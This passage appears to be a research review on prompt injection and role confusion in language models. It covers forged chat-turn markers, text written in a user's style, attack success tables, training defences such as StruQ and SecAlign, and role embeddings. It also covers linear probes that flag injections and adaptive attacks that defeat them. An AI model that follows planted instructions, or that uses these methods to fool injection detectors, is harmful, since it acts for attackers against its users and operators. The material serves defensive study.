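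To create misleading content, researchers paste the text of several consecutive messages into a single message without markers between them, so text that sounds like a user can appear inside a tool result. To create false structure, they fill every message with random web text, which cannot be used to identify the speaker, and add forged markers made of ordinary tokens.

False structure fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with false structure. Few models seemed to rely on the correct rule.

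The contrast between models is more informative than the exact rates, because the results changed with the wording of the question and the researchers report only the most effective of several forged formats for each model. Reporting only the most effective format also biases any comparison between structure and content towards structure. Answering a question about a message is a different task from deciding whether to obey it, though the two seem to be connected. In another experiment, the researchers asked two open models about parts of tool results, and the models misattributed a part only when it came from an injection that had fooled them.

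### Planted text with a user's authority

Edelman and colleagues tested an attack that combines both kinds of cue. They ran it on commercial models in AgentDojo's office-work tasks, using planted text that imitated the formatting of a new user turn and a user's writing style. The tokenizer split the forged markers into ordinary tokens, so the real boundaries of the tool result stayed intact.

The control column in the table gives the rate at which each model carried out the same malicious tasks for the real user.

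| Model | Planted in a tool result | Control: user asks | Planted rate as a share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Four of the six models followed planted instructions at nearly the same rate as direct instructions from the user. The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed planted instructions about two thirds as often as direct ones, so they must have distinguished the sources at least some of the time.

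The attacker in this test had an advantage because the researchers didn't escape the injected text. Escaping replaces characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes, which makes a forged turn look less like a real one. AgentDojo normally does this by writing tool results in a format called YAML. With YAML, planted tasks still succeeded 86.6% as often as direct requests on GPT-5.4, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another format, and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. The lack of escaping therefore doesn't explain most of the attack's success on these two models. The researchers didn't retest the other four.

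Another, simpler test used 24 tasks, each of which could serve as either the user's request or the attacker's. Attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model showed almost no resistance in AgentDojo, so resisting attacks in one setting is weak evidence that a model will resist them in another.

### A toy model of how the mistake arises

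Edelman and colleagues trained very small transformers on artificial conversations to study how a model comes to rely on the wrong cue. User and tool messages consisted of meaningless tokens drawn at different frequencies, which gave each role a recognisable "style". The model had to reply one way to user messages and another way to tool results, so its reply showed which role it had inferred.

The researchers also worked out mathematically how a two-layer network could combine content and structure. A simplified version of their formula is

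z = (1 − w) × C + w × R

The model infers that the speaker is a user if z is positive and a tool if z is negative. C measures how much the content resembles a user's. It is a weighted average of the tokens' scores, where each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's frequency in user messages to its frequency in tool messages. R is +1 if the last role name that the model accepts is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w sets how much structure counts.

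Suppose a model treats forged markers the same as genuine ones. The table shows what it infers about four tool results, using invented values for C and two settings of w. The correct answer is negative in every row.

| Tool result | C | R | z when w = 0.2 | z when w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool text | −0.4 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.70 |
| Text in a user's style | +0.4 | −1 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
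| Forged user marker, then tool text | −0.4 | +1 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Forged user marker, then text in a user's style | +0.4 | +1 | +0.52 | +0.70 |

Raising w corrects the mistake in the second row but creates one in the third. The last row is wrong at either setting. A model that accepted only genuine markers would have R = −1 in every row and, at w = 0.5, would get every row right. But if the training conversations contain no forged markers, a model that would accept them gives the same replies during training as one that would ignore them, so training can't favour the one that would ignore them.

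The trained models behaved much like this example. The researchers first trained them on unstructured text, mixed with some documents that labelled speakers in ordinary tokens, and then on clean conversations with genuine control tokens. After this, the models handled clean conversations and false structure almost perfectly, but misleading content fooled them. The researchers then trained them on conversations in which some messages had the other role's style but the replies followed the true role. This fixed most of the mistakes with misleading content, but false structure now fooled the models. Attacks that combined misleading content with false structure worked both before and after this last round of training.

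The models' attention changed in the same way. Before the last phase, they attended mainly to the words of the preceding message, and afterwards to the most recent role name that seemed to start a message, whether or not it was genuine. The formula shows that a two-layer network can change in this way, but the researchers don't prove that training must produce the change. The result may also depend on the labelled documents in the first phase, which made up a tenth of the data and made it useful for the models to rely on markers written in ordinary tokens. Internet text also contains transcripts and chat logs, but probably in a different proportion.

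Edelman and colleagues then checked the idea on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on false structure, then used Who Said What to test both on attacks they had left out of training.

| Test, share of correct answers | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on false structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
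| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked almost perfectly against its own kind of attack and transferred little or not at all to the other. This supports the conclusion that a model can become robust to one false cue and remain completely vulnerable to another. The experiment doesn't confirm the broader claim that training against misleading content makes false structure more dangerous. The original model already failed every test with forged markers, so it couldn't get worse on those, and it improved on the other formats.

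### How much genuine markers count

Ye and colleagues go further and claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's internal vectors. Their results suggest that style has a strong effect, especially in gpt-oss-20b, but other evidence shows that markers matter too.

In their own agent experiment, the five framings that gave the planted command the highest user probability all imitated the role markers of a chat format, so even false structure was evidently a powerful cue. Genuine control tokens also have a separate effect in some model families, since Zhan and colleagues found that forged turns worked less well when their markers were encoded as ordinary text.

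*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested position, role and written labels separately on 14 open models, using harmless conflicts between instructions, such as several rules for how to write a field name. On the two gpt-oss models, a written label gave an instruction less authority than the real role did. When the instruction came last in a genuine developer message, the models followed it in about 88% of the conflicts where they followed one side. When the same words came last in a user message, with a label naming the operator as their source, the models followed them in 54% to 63% of such conflicts.

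This is hard to reconcile with another result from Ye and colleagues. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a genuine system message at token position 100. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave that message an average 5% probability of being system text, while the probability for unmarked text near the start approached 100%. If position alone determined authority, a late developer message should have had little authority in the tests by Laddha and colleagues. The two experiments used different measures and different roles, since gpt-oss has separate system and developer messages. The model may also represent the role of a late message in a way that the probe doesn't detect.

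Position has a large effect in other families. When the operator's instruction came first in the system message, Qwen 3 models followed it in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later messages, Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. These results measure obedience, so they don't show that Qwen 3 mistakes who is speaking. It may identify the operator correctly and still follow the later instruction.

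Putting an instruction in the real system role can even appear to reduce its authority. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an early instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it came in the system or developer message than when it came as labelled text in a user message. But chat templates put tool descriptions in the same system or developer turn, so the instruction's position relative to those descriptions also changed. The drop disappeared in tasks about output format, which had no such tools.

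Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, also found that the effect of the system role varies between models. They gave eight models pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They measured how often each model followed the system message's rule over the user's, and how often it followed the same rule when both were in one user message. Putting the rule in the system message raised the rate by 45 points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 for Llama-3.1-8B.

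A negative difference may come from the message boundary rather than from a preference for whoever has less authority. Laddha and colleagues found that models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Moving a rule out of a shared message could therefore weaken it even if the model ignored roles. By the same reasoning, the positive differences may understate the effect of the role.

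Style, false structure, position and genuine markers all influence which instructions a model follows, and how much each matters varies by model family and task. Ye and colleagues' account fits forged reasoning best, where changing the style but keeping the argument removed most of the attack's effect.

### Limits of linear probes

A probe finds a direction in the model's vectors that separates its training examples, but other directions may carry information that it ignores. Suppose a reasoning marker changes two entries of a vector by (2, 0), and a reasoning style changes them by (3, 4). A probe trained only on markers uses only the first entry, because the second never varied with the role in its training examples. It would classify both texts as reasoning, although the model could use the second entry to tell them apart. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that style and markers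 are the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

The probe must also divide all of its probability among the roles it was trained on, with no option for unclear text, so its results can look more certain than the model's own representation. This limitation doesn't explain why unmarked text so consistently gets the role its style suggests, and that consistency remains the best evidence for the researchers' account.

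A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe has found. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97%, but a classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing styles and which rule was in the system message reached 80%. Three standard ways of fitting a probe also produced directions that were nearly unrelated to one another, though each separated the two outcomes well.

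The researchers then steered the model by adding such directions to its vectors while it wrote its replies. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system message in 13.2% of its coherent replies without steering. Adding the direction with the best separation raised this only to 15.6%, while adding the average of four directions, each fitted to one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Ye and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on their role directions. Their probes show where role information can be read, but it remains uncertain whether the model reads it from there.

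Ye and colleagues trained their probes on single marked passages, but Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations were more reliable detectors. Probes trained on single passages may therefore miss part of how a model tracks several speakers.

Readers can just as easily overinterpret what a model writes about a source. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported that models detected forged authority in 98.7% of trials and obeyed it in 99.3%. The revised version withdraws the claim that the models recognised the forgery. The automatic check had mostly matched negated phrases. In 150 repeated trials, the two judges never agreed that a reply called the authority fabricated.

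## Can models be trained or built to keep roles apart?

Developers can train a model on conversations that contain planted instructions, change its input so that every token carries a role label, or use probes to check its internal vectors for role confusion while it runs. All three methods reduce successful attacks in published tests. Trained defences work well against fixed lists of attacks but much worse against attackers who search for a weakness. Role labels and probes have been tested less against such attackers.

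### Training a model to rank instructions

Early chat models learned to follow instructions but not to choose between them when they conflicted. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations in which instructions from different roles either agree or conflict.

Researchers created training examples in which the instructions in different roles agree by splitting a single request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the roles. The system message might ask for a poem, and the user might add the language and the length. The model learned to write the poem it would have written if the whole request had come from the system message.

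When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For example, if the system message asks for a Spanish translation of the user's text, and the text contains an order to print a certain word, the model should translate that order into Spanish. To collect such replies, the researchers temporarily added a warning to the system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded replies in which the model still obeyed the injected order, then trained the model on the rest without the warning. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections into search results.

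The paper reports that robustness rose by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on attack types left out of the training data, such as injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without any training, worked far less well. The trained model still followed most harmless instructions from lower roles, but it refused more often on two sets of borderline prompts. One set contained innocent questions about the system message, and the other contained harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

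Resistance to jailbreaks also rose, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. But according to their appendix, they placed the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. Ranking the roles correctly would not have led the model to refuse them, so the improvement must have another cause.

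These tests used fixed sets of attacks, and the researchers expected stronger attacks to still succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by training models on a hierarchy of five levels and taking the severity of a violation into account. Letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a violation near the bottom of the hierarchy.

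### Separate channels for instructions and data

A simpler scheme has only two ranks, a trusted instruction and untrusted data. In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), an application submits the two separately. A program joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until no copies remain, because deleting one copy can create another. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

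The model also has to learn what the separation means. Each ordinary training example consists of an instruction p, some data d and a correct reply r. Chen and colleagues left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter of them, they added the instruction p′ and data d′ from another example to the end of the data:

(p, d, r) becomes (p, d ⊕ p′ ⊕ d′, r)

Suppose p asks whether an email is trying to sell something, d is a sales email, and p′ asks for the capital of France. The correct reply is still "yes", with no mention of Paris. In the last quarter, the added text also contained an invented reply to the first instruction and role labels in various made-up formats, so that it looked like a new exchange. (Examples that had no data to begin with stayed unchanged.)

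The researchers trained two base models from 2023 in this way and tested them on 208 tasks. An attack succeeded if the model printed a specific harmless word. The table compares these models with versions given ordinary instruction training.

| Attack | Llama-7B: ordinary | Llama-7B: StruQ | Mistral-7B: ordinary | Mistral-7B: StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction only | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
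| Forged exchange in the model's own format | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Forged exchange in a similar format (worst case) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Injection written by another model for each task | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Search using the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks with almost no loss in quality. Llama's win rate against an older OpenAI model went from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's went from 80.0% to 78.7%. But attacks found by gradient search, which requires access to the model's weights, still succeeded more than half the time.

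In 68% of the injections that the other automated attack produced against the StruQ models, the planted text was closely related to the original task. The training examples had combined unrelated tasks, so the models had rarely been trained to ignore instructions related to the task they were given.

StruQ's new markers may also be vulnerable to attacks that use similar ordinary tokens. Standard instruction training was too short for the model to learn a useful input vector for a new token from scratch, so the researchers started each marker with the vector of a similar ordinary token. Training then moved the two vectors apart, but perhaps not very far. An attack using the ordinary counterpart of one marker was "somewhat effective", and the researchers had to filter that string as well. This fits Zhan and colleagues' later finding that the vector of a nearby ordinary token can have the same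 effect as that of a reserved one.

### Learning from a good and a bad reply

StruQ trains a model to imitate good replies. SecAlign, published in 2025 by a team that included two of StruQ's developers, uses preference optimization, which also gives the model a bad reply to avoid. For the sales email with the added question, the good reply would be "yes" and the bad reply "Paris". In its standard form, this kind of training increases the margin

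margin = log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))

where P is the probability that the model now gives to a reply and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. If training raises "yes" from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers "Paris" from 0.6 to 0.06, the margin is log 3 − log 0.1, or about 3.4. Imitation rewards only the first change, and the bad reply becomes less likely only as a side effect.

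Meta SecAlign, also from 2025, is a general-purpose model built to resist prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues suggest testing StruQ and both SecAlign models with their same-text comparison, which changes a forged marker's token ids but not its characters. The test, which they haven't run, would show whether the training stops the model from treating reserved ids as authoritative or only teaches it to recognise suspicious text.

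### What does a model learn from this training?

A model can give all the right replies in training without learning to identify roles. According to Zhan and colleagues, Zihao Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models identify roles through shortcuts, such as the type of task and how close a passage is to the start of the text. If the trusted instruction always comes first in training, a model that follows the first instruction gives the same replies as one that follows the trusted instruction.

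StruQ's training data has this ambiguity. The trusted instruction comes before the data in every training example and every test, so the low attack success rates don't show which of the two rules the models learned.

Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish role perception from attack memorization. A model with role perception ignores a command on a web page because it identifies the command as coming from a tool. Attack memorization makes a model ignore commands that resemble ones it was trained to resist, which gives little protection against new wordings. They conclude that current defences depend on memorization.

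The researchers also argue that memorization has drawbacks even when it works. A model could learn to distrust any text that sounds like its own reasoning, but unless it can tell forged reasoning from real reasoning, it has to distrust both. Similarly, a model that refuses all requests to upload files will refuse its user's legitimate ones. The argument is plausible, but the researchers don't measure these drawbacks.

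Their conclusion about memorization may be too broad. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed planted tasks less often than when a real user gave them the same tasks. That difference could come from perceiving roles or from treating the attack's format as suspicious.

### Putting a role label on every token

A chat template normally marks a role only at the edges of a message, and the model has to carry that information to all the words in between. Wallace and colleagues suggested special vectors for messages of different rank as a possible next step. Tong Wu and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025, called instructional segment embeddings (ISE), and Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman proposed a similar one. The input vector of token i becomes

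xᵢ = E(tᵢ) + s(rᵢ)

where E(tᵢ) is the usual vector for the token id tᵢ, and s(rᵢ) is a learned vector for the role rᵢ. Suppose the vector for "garden" is (3, 1), the user vector is (1, 0) and the tool vector is (0, −2). The word then enters the model as (4, 1) in a user's message and as (3, −1) in a tool result.

ASIDE, a method by Egor Zverev and colleagues, separates instructions from data by rotation instead of addition:

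xᵢ = E(tᵢ) for instructions, and xᵢ = R · E(tᵢ) for data

R is a fixed quarter turn applied to the vector's entries in pairs, so the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). A rotation doesn't change the lengths of vectors or the angles between them, so two words with similar vectors as instructions also have similar vectors as data. The model still needs training to use the rotated vectors.

Roles can also be separated without changing the token vectors. Transformers also receive a number for each token's position, and Wang and colleagues used these numbers to counter the shortcuts they had found. If a system message occupies positions 0 to 49, the next message would normally start at 50. With a gap of 100, it starts at 150, which signals the boundary to the model without a marker. In *Multi-stream LLMs* (2026), Guinan Su and colleagues give each role its own stream of tokens instead of joining all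 the messages into one sequence.

These designs have an advantage over markers if the software assigns the labels from its own record of who wrote what. An attacker who types a forged marker into a web page can't change the page's role vector, rotation, position numbers or stream. But the model has to learn to rely on the label more than the text, and training on clean conversations doesn't teach it to.

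Edelman and colleagues point out that role vectors, position gaps and separate streams reportedly improve resistance to prompt injection but weren't tested against injections with forged markers. Their criticism doesn't include ASIDE.

### Role labels against forged markers

*Nameless Tokenization* fills part of this gap by testing three models released by the developers of these methods. All three have the same base model and instruction training. One has no separation between instructions and data, one uses ISE and one uses ASIDE. Each cell of the table gives the number for default tokenization first, then the number for nameless tokenization, which keeps reserved ids out of messages.

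| Measure | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% / 86.1% | 85.1% / 85.5% | 74.7% / 74.7% |
| Success of a plain injection | 7.4% / 7.4% | 15.5% / 15.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Success of misspelled markers | 74.0% / 74.0% | 5.4% / 5.4% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Success of a forged user turn | 61.1% / 60.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Success of a forged system turn | 98.0% / 66.6% | 20.6% / 63.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

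The paper concludes that tokenizer protection adds nothing when a developer has trained a model to separate instructions from data, but that this training lowers accuracy by 11.4 points. Both conclusions fit ASIDE, which stopped practically every attack and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 74.7%, but they don't fit ISE. ISE lowered accuracy by only one point, and the tokenizer still made a large difference.

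That difference isn't always an improvement. With ISE, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of a forged user turn from 26.0% to 2.0% but tripled the rate for a forged system turn. The same mixed result had occurred in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B.

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so the highest success rate in each column matters more than the average. Nameless tokenization lowers that maximum from 98.0% to 74.0% for the model without separation, but raises it from 26.0% to 63.2% for the ISE model. An operator who adds tokenizer protection to a model with role vectors should therefore test the two defences together.

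ISE also doubled the success rate of plain injections, which contain no markers. A role vector evidently helped this model discount false boundaries but did not teach it to treat the user's text purely as data.

The comparison covers only one base model and a planted instruction that asks for a meaningless code, so ASIDE's loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger with other models or instructions. It also includes no attack designed specifically against ISE or ASIDE, and an adaptive attacker might overturn ASIDE's near-perfect record.

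### Comparing the model's belief with the true role

The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool. Edelman and colleagues use this record to detect attacks without retraining the model. If the model's internal vectors indicate that part of a tool result came from another source, the software can raise an alarm.

An initial approach was to ask the model who had sent each passage, which reliably exposed ordinary injections. But the extra questions require more computation, and an attacker can plant an instruction to attribute everything to a tool. With that instruction, the method caught none of the injections on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

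The second version uses a linear probe to read the answer from the model's vectors. The researchers trained the probe on artificial conversations whose messages are all random tokens. Random text has no style, so the probe has to learn how the genuine markers affect the vectors.

The probe gives each token in a tool result a score for how strongly the model seems to treat it as text from the user or the assistant. The score for the whole result is the highest of these:

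alarm if max(p₁, …, pₙ) > threshold

Suppose one token in a short injection scores 0.97, and the 99 harmless tokens around it score 0.01 each. The average is only about 0.02, so an attacker could add harmless text to hide the injection from a detector that uses the average. The maximum stays at 0.97 however much harmless text the attacker adds.

The researchers tested the probe on seven kinds of injection in their own agent tasks, along with injections in AgentDojo. They counted only injections that succeeded at least once in eight attempts, since the model can resist the others without the probe. The probe caught more than 99% of these attacks on both models, with no false alarms on the clean examples. It also caught every injection that contained the sentence designed to defeat direct questions.

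At false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, the range the researchers compared, the probe trained on random text detected role confusion better than three alternatives. One was the best of more than 100 role probes built by the method of Ye and colleagues, who had left detection as an open question. The other two were probes trained on examples of real injections, similar to the attacks in the test.

The false-alarm rate in daily use is less certain. The clean examples were 2,156 agent runs and conversations. Even if these were typical, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14% (three divided by 2,156). The researchers also measured the trade-off on the test data, whereas an operator must set the threshold in advance. Tool results that contain chat logs could be a particular problem because they include text that sounds like a user.

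The probe can't detect a prompt injection that doesn't imitate another role. If an agent correctly identifies text as part of a web page but still follows the injection in it, there is no mismatch to find. Classifiers trained on injections, such as PIShield, could in principle catch these injections, but they depend more on the examples in their training data.

Commercial developers already use related methods. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which discusses linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions. They don't report whether such probes were active when their attack fooled that model.

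### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures protection against people who don't change their methods. In practice, attackers can study a defence after the developer has settled on it and then try again, as Milad Nasr and colleagues describe in the title of their 2026 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Ye and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that human testers and adaptive attacks routinely reach success rates near 100% on models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

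Zhan and colleagues show how much the choice of test can matter for one defence, which encodes forged markers as ordinary text. They first attacked it with six alternative spellings chosen in advance, then searched over more than 100 spellings per model and tested the best one on new cases.

| Model | Attack success without the defence | With the defence: best of six fixed spellings | With the defence: best spelling found by search |
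|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On GLM-4.5, the defence appears to prevent well over half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when it is tested with the fixed spellings, but it prevents almost none after the search. Typed text still cannot produce a reserved id, but an attacker may not need one.

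Edelman and colleagues tested the role probe against the sentence that defeats direct questions, but they report no equivalent search for text optimised to fool the probe. Such an attack would need text that the model follows as if it came from the user but that the probe classifies as tool output. If the internal signal that the probe measures is also what makes models follow planted text, suppressing that signal should also stop them from following the text. If a different signal is responsible, an attacker could fool the probe and still control the model.
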